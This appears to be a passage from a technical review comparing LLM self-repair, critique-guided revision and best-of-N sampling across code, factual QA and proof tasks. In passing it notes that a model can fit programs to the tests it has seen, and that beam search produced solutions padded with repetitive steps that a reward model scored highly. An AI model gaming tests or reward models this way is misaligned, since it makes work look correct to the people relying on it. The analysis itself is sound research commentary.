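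4. Run the repairs on the same tests.

The baseline sampled as many independent programs as the repair method wrote in total, and ran them on the same tests. Both methods could therefore identify a correct program equally well, but only the repair method put the test results into the prompt.

The results depended on the split between first drafts and repairs. On 300 tasks from APPS, a set of programming problems of varying difficulty, GPT-4 did best with many first drafts and few repairs. Ten drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 independent programs. GPT-3.5 gained very little from repair on APPS at any setting. Olausson and colleagues suggest that more first drafts make it more likely that one is close enough to a solution to fix. These comparisons count programs and leave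 out the explanations, but the overall trends were the same when they counted tokens.

When a stronger model explained the errors in a weaker model's programs, such as GPT-4 explaining errors made by GPT-3.5, repair beat both independent sampling and ordinary self-repair at every budget. But the baseline drew programs only from the weaker model, and anyone who can use GPT-4 to explain errors can also use it to write programs. The experiment therefore shows that accurate explanations help, but not whether explaining errors is a better use of GPT-4 than writing the programs.

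In a smaller experiment, 16 programmers explained the faults in 40 failed programs written by GPT-4. Each program received explanations from two programmers, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. The table shows the share of repairs that passed the tests.

| Difficulty | Explained by GPT-4 | Explained by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
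| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from human programmers. The programmers also had knowledge that no selector in the study had. These figures measure how much repair improves with better feedback, but not how much time that feedback takes, because nobody recorded how long the programmers spent.

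### Separating the test result from the extra attempt

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) observes that people tend to accept three assumptions about self-repair together: *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) lists them as the value of showing the failed program again, the value of the test evidence, and an advantage over fresh sampling with the same output budget. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested them one at a time on 378 short Python tasks. After a failed first attempt, small Qwen2.5-Coder models got up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

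- the original task and nothing else;
- the task, the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong;
- the task, the failed program and the actual test result;
- all of that, plus an instruction to diagnose the fault in writing before trying again.

Every condition stopped at the first program to pass the tests, so fresh sampling had the same check as repair.

| Model size | First attempt | Fresh retries | Failed program shown | Test result added | Written diagnosis added |
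|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Compared with a single attempt, retrying with test results seems to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 percentage points, while fresh retries raise it by 18.3 and use half the tokens. For the two smaller models, just showing the failed program lowered the score by six or seven points, a drop too large to attribute to chance. At every model size, adding the test result brought no detectable improvement over only saying that the program had failed.

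Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. A model wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries when its previous program was in the prompt, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. Longer prompts alone do not seem to cause the loss, since adding solved examples of other tasks made no measurable difference. The written diagnosis reduced the anchoring somewhat but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as fresh retries.

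The loss shrank as first attempts improved, and the same pattern appeared in two DeepSeek models. A better model's failed program is usually a better starting point. The results therefore give strong reason for caution with small models but are a weak guide to large ones. The evidence on small models is also mixed, because Verma mentions placebo-controlled work on models below 1.5 billion parameters in which real feedback did beat an empty notice.

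Repair looks more favourable with larger and newer models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to four repairs after a first attempt. Pass rates rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on 257 simpler tasks, with most of the gain in the first two repairs. These figures compare up to five attempts with one, the same kind of comparison that made feedback look useful in Verma's experiment. Arimbur also compared token efficiency and found that repair did better relative to independent resampling as models became more capable.

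Some of the reported gain also has little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval partly because its reasoning text had sometimes prevented the software from extracting its first program. The error messages also came from the same tests that decided the score, so they could reveal a requirement that the task description left unclear. Independent sampling doesn't give the model this information, even though the tests select among the samples. This is a real advantage of repair when the tests define what the user wants, but when they cover only part of it, the model can fit its program to the tests it has seen.

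The success of repair also depends on the kind of error. Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of programs that ran and gave the wrong output. A wrong output often means the model misunderstood the problem, and the failing case may not correct the misunderstanding. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites a similar finding from competitive programming, where repeated sampling could beat repair over several turns because the main difficulty was understanding the problem.

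### Critiques based on web searches

Test results can show a model that its program is wrong, whereas a search can supply the right answer. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a factual question, search Google to check the answer, write a critique based on what it found, and correct the answer, for up to three rounds. The table gives the exact-match accuracy of ChatGPT (the early 2023 version of GPT-3.5) on 500 questions from each of three datasets.

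| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, reasoning step by step | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Majority vote over ten answers | 52.6% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| Critique without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| Critique with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Critique with search, wrong answers only | 69.6% | 80.9% | 44.3% |
| Best-of-N, chosen with the answer key | 60.9% | 82.0% | 42.0% |

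The last two rows show the paper's comparison with best-of-N. Critique used the answer key to decide which answers to correct, and best-of-N used it to choose among new answers. On average, critique scored 3.3 points higher with ChatGPT and 4.5 points higher with an older model, although best-of-N scored higher on TriviaQA with ChatGPT.

Gou and colleagues conclude that critiques pinpoint errors and offer usable suggestions, but in their comparison only the critique method, not best-of-N, could search the web. When they removed the search tool, most of the gain over a single answer disappeared, so the retrieved facts probably mattered more than the critique format. A fair comparison would let best-of-N search before writing each answer. They tested one method that searches while answering, and it did worse than critique with search, but it produced only one answer per question.

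CRITIC also reduced toxic text, using feedback from Perspective API, a service that scores passages for insults, profanity and similar faults. With ChatGPT, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. The same service measured the outcome, so any toxicity it failed to detect would have been missing from both the feedback and the results. A selector could also have used the service's scores to keep the least toxic of several continuations.

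### Training a model to revise

Because prompted models often revise badly, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, trained PaLM 2-S*, a Google model from 2023, to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems. For each training question, they sampled 64 answers and assembled sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They then fine-tuned the model on these sequences. The model receives no written critique or new facts when it revises, so it has to work out what to change from its earlier attempts.

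The earlier answers in the training sequences were always wrong, so the model had never practised leaving a right answer alone. At test time it turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones. If its first answers were right 20% of the time, these errors would lower accuracy by 7.6 percentage points in one round, and revision would have to correct 9.5% of the wrong answers to offset the loss.

Snell and colleagues kept every answer in the chain of revisions and selected one at the end, either by majority vote or with a verifier, a reward model trained to predict correctness. They selected among parallel samples in the same two ways, so neither method had better information for choosing an answer. With the same number of answers, the chain of revisions beat parallel sampling under both kinds of selection. This is among the clearer results in favour of revision because a difference in selection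 can't explain the gain, although the comparison doesn't account for the longer time revision takes.

They also split the budget between several independent chains of revisions. The verifier picked the best answer in each chain and then the best of those. With 128 answers in total, one long chain did best on the easiest questions, while a mixture of revision and parallel sampling did better on harder ones. Their explanation is that revision refines an approach that is already roughly right, whereas parallel sampling covers different approaches.

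That pattern does not always hold. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues described earlier, putting every previous answer in the prompt helped most on the hardest problems and slightly hurt results on the easier ones. Yu and colleagues used newer models and did not train them to revise. The two studies may also have measured difficulty differently, since Snell and colleagues ranked questions by how often their own model solved them.

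The paper's best-known claim is that choosing the right mixture for each level of difficulty beats best-of-N with up to four times less compute. The main text gives this as 64 answers against 256, and a figure caption as 128 against 512. But Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to each question to estimate its difficulty, and they acknowledge that they left these out of the comparison. Someone who followed the procedure for one new question would draw 2,112 answers (2,048 plus 64) to match best-of-N with 256. The method therefore saves compute only if difficulty can be estimated with little compute. The saving does not depend on knowing the correct answers, because difficulty estimated from the verifier's scores gave a similar saving.

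The same paper also tested beam search, in which the model proposes several next steps, a reward model scores them, and the program continues only from the best. Beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets and on fairly hard questions. At large budgets it fell behind, and on easy questions its accuracy dropped as the search widened. Some of the solutions it found were padded with repetitive steps that the reward model apparently scored highly. The reward model's errors affect the result more when its scores are used at every step than when they are used once at the end.

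### Training a model to use repeated critiques

Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2024), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, trained models on written feedback. The tasks had constraints that a program or classifier can check, such as completing a sentence in exactly four words. After each attempt, an automatic critic returns a score and a short message about what is wrong. During training, the model gets up to four attempts and its reward is its best score, so it learns to explore and improve over a conversation.

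At test time, the untrained model, a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the new model all received the same critiques and the same number of attempts, and the critic's score determined the final answer. The table gives average success rates for Llama 3 8B with 20 attempts, after training on five tasks together.

| Training | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 84.2% |
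| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with repeated critiques | 90.8% | 85.2% |

Training with critiques improved results by about four points on familiar tasks and one on new ones. In a test with Llama 2 on one task, the trained model did considerably worse when the feedback messages were replaced with only the word "incorrect", so it was using their content. Bezalel and colleagues compared training methods, and every model in their table revised its answers. The critic's score would also be a nearly ideal selector for best-of-20, and this method would have to beat that baseline.

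### Training a critic by its results

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate critic, CTRL, and left the programming model that revises the answers unchanged. They first used a simulation to show why a critic might help. In the simulation, the first answer is right 10% of the time. A weak critic repairs 15% of wrong answers per round and preserves 70% of right ones, while a strong critic repairs 30% and preserves 90%. After several attempts, an imperfect checker accepts or rejects each answer, and the system returns one of the accepted answers.

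The table shows the results of these settings after a very large number of attempts, if the system picks at random among the accepted answers. The weak checker accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while the strong checker accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| How the system produces answers | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 18% | 28% |
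| Revision with the weak critic | 50% | 64% |
| Revision with the strong critic | 86% | 91% |

In the simulation, a strong critic with a weak checker does far better than independent draws with a strong checker, but the assumptions determine this result. Even the "weak" critic repairs wrong answers more often than a fresh draw would be right, and it preserves 70% of right answers, while a fresh draw would be right only 10% of the time. The checker also only accepts or rejects each answer, so drawing more independent answers soon stops helping. With a reward model that reliably ranked right answers above wrong ones, more draws would keep helping. The simulation describes well what a useful critic would do, but it isn't evidence that such a critic exists.

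The training supplies that evidence. Unlike the feedback model in HelpSteer3, which learned to imitate people, CTRL learned from what its critiques achieved:

1. A model with access to test results writes critiques of failed and successful programs.
2. The critic learns to produce similar critiques without seeing the test results.
3. The critic then writes several critiques of each program, the programming model revises according to each, and reinforcement learning rewards the critiques whose revisions pass the tests.

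Xie and colleagues trained on about 18,800 programming problems. The table gives the results on CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B writing and revising the programs. The last two columns are percentages of all problems.

| Source of the critique | Rounds | Problems solved | Made right | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.9% | – | – |
| Programming model | 1 | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
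| Programming model, shown test results | 1 | 11.8% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| CTRL after step 2 | 1 | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| CTRL | 1 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.5% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| CTRL | 5 | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.8% |

CTRL receives no test results when it is in use, yet one of its critiques helped as much as a critique from an untrained model that did receive them. Training the critic by imitation alone gained almost nothing, because its critiques led the programming model to break nearly as many correct programs as it fixed. Adding reinforcement learning corrected this imbalance. CTRL also led to larger rewrites than self-critique did, which may have helped the model avoid the anchoring that Verma observed.

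The gains were much smaller in other tests. Five rounds raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.7% on MBPP+, the simpler tasks that Verma used. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, CTRL raised the score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, but on LiveCodeBench the untrained Qwen critic did slightly better than CTRL.

Independent sampling appears only in the simulation. Five rounds of critique and revision take up to eleven model calls, so the missing experiment is to sample eleven programs and use CTRL to choose among them. The best-of-N baseline should select without test results, because CTRL also works without them. Xie and colleagues could already run this experiment, since CTRL ends each critique with a verdict. On a general benchmark for judge models, they used those verdicts to pick the better of two answers and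 were right 64.3% of the time.

### Critiques used only in training

Training on critiques can also improve a model's first answers, so that no later revision is needed. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B criticise the answers of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which then revised them. One of their methods trains the small model to give its revised answer straight away, and the other trains it to predict the critique. The table compares single answers after training, without any critique.

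| Training method | Logic puzzles | MATH500 | Story writing (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.20 |
| Reinforcement learning, no critiques | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.83 |
| Reinforcement learning over two turns, with critiques | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.41 |
| Learning the revised answer | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.80 |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.40 |

The third row used the same kind of critiques as the two rows below it, so information alone cannot explain the difference. Ordinary two-turn training taught the model to respond to a critique but did not improve what it wrote before receiving one. The gain is very large on the puzzles and modest in mathematics. A language model judged the stories, so the usual doubts about model judges apply. On a broader writing benchmark with its own judge, the same training raised scores by at most one point out of ten.

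Song and colleagues also let the model that had learned to predict critiques criticise itself for up to five rounds. It improved more than models without that training, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. These results don't show whether revising is better than sampling, because the training produces a better policy that either method could start from. However, the training does mean that most of the work of critiquing is done once, before the model is used.

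### When good feedback fails

A better critic improves revision only to the extent that the model uses its feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes models that did not fully use even near-perfect feedback. The researchers ruled out several causes, including the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning, but did not find the actual cause. Changing how they sampled the revisions helped only modestly.

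Other experiments had similar results. Even with explanations from human programmers, GPT-4's repairs failed almost half the time. In the earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, most revisions failed even with step-by-step critiques, although some critiques were faulty.

This kind of ceiling matters when a selector can recognise right answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on every question, and accurate feedback eventually repairs 60% of its wrong answers but never the rest. Revision then reaches at most 76% accuracy, while a selector that always recognises a right answer reaches 78% with three independent samples. But on questions the model never gets right unaided, feedback that repairs even a few answers beats any number of samples.

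### Proofs written, checked and revised

Long mathematical proofs should suit revision, since one wrong step can invalidate pages of otherwise correct work. A proof in ordinary language can't be checked by running tests or by voting on a short final answer, so both best-of-N sampling and revision depend on a model's judgement of the whole argument.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that combines revision and selection on a very large scale. One model writes 64 proofs of a problem and checks each proof 64 times. The program keeps the proofs with the highest average scores and pairs them with the written checks, and the model writes a refined proof from each pair. The cycle repeats until one proof passes all 64 of its checks, up to a limit of 16 times. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 98.3% of the points on the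 2024 Putnam, a university contest. The first round alone takes 4,096 checks, so best-of-N sampling with the same amount of compute could generate a very large number of proofs, or check a smaller number very carefully.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) mentions that Nomos achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam without using feedback to refine its proofs. Nomos wrote proofs in parallel, scored them and consolidated the results. The paper also cites a verify-and-refine loop that reached gold-medal level with publicly available models. These systems differ in their models, training and budgets, so their scores are not evidence of which design is better.

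Best-of-N results depend heavily on how the selector judges proofs, so a weak selector would make revision look better by comparison. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and then chose among them. Comparing proofs in pairs worked better than scoring them separately, and the best ranking method improved accuracy by 17%. Pairwise comparison takes more model calls, and *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) recommends a compromise: use a knockout tournament to narrow the candidates, then have a judge score the few that remain.

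Critiques can also be used to choose between answers. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) tests models on research-level proofs in theoretical computer science. Two base models each produced a proof for every problem, using a process that already included revision. The second model then wrote eight critiques of the first model's proof. The system submitted that proof if the second model judged it correct in more than half of the critiques, and otherwise submitted the second model's own proof. This solved 71.0% of the problems, while a perfect choice between the two proofs would have solved 72.3%. The small gap overstates how well the rule chooses, because the choice matters only on problems where exactly one proof is correct. But the rule used no answer key. It relied on the observation that a model judges its own proofs poorly and another model's proofs fairly well, which is also relevant to revision.
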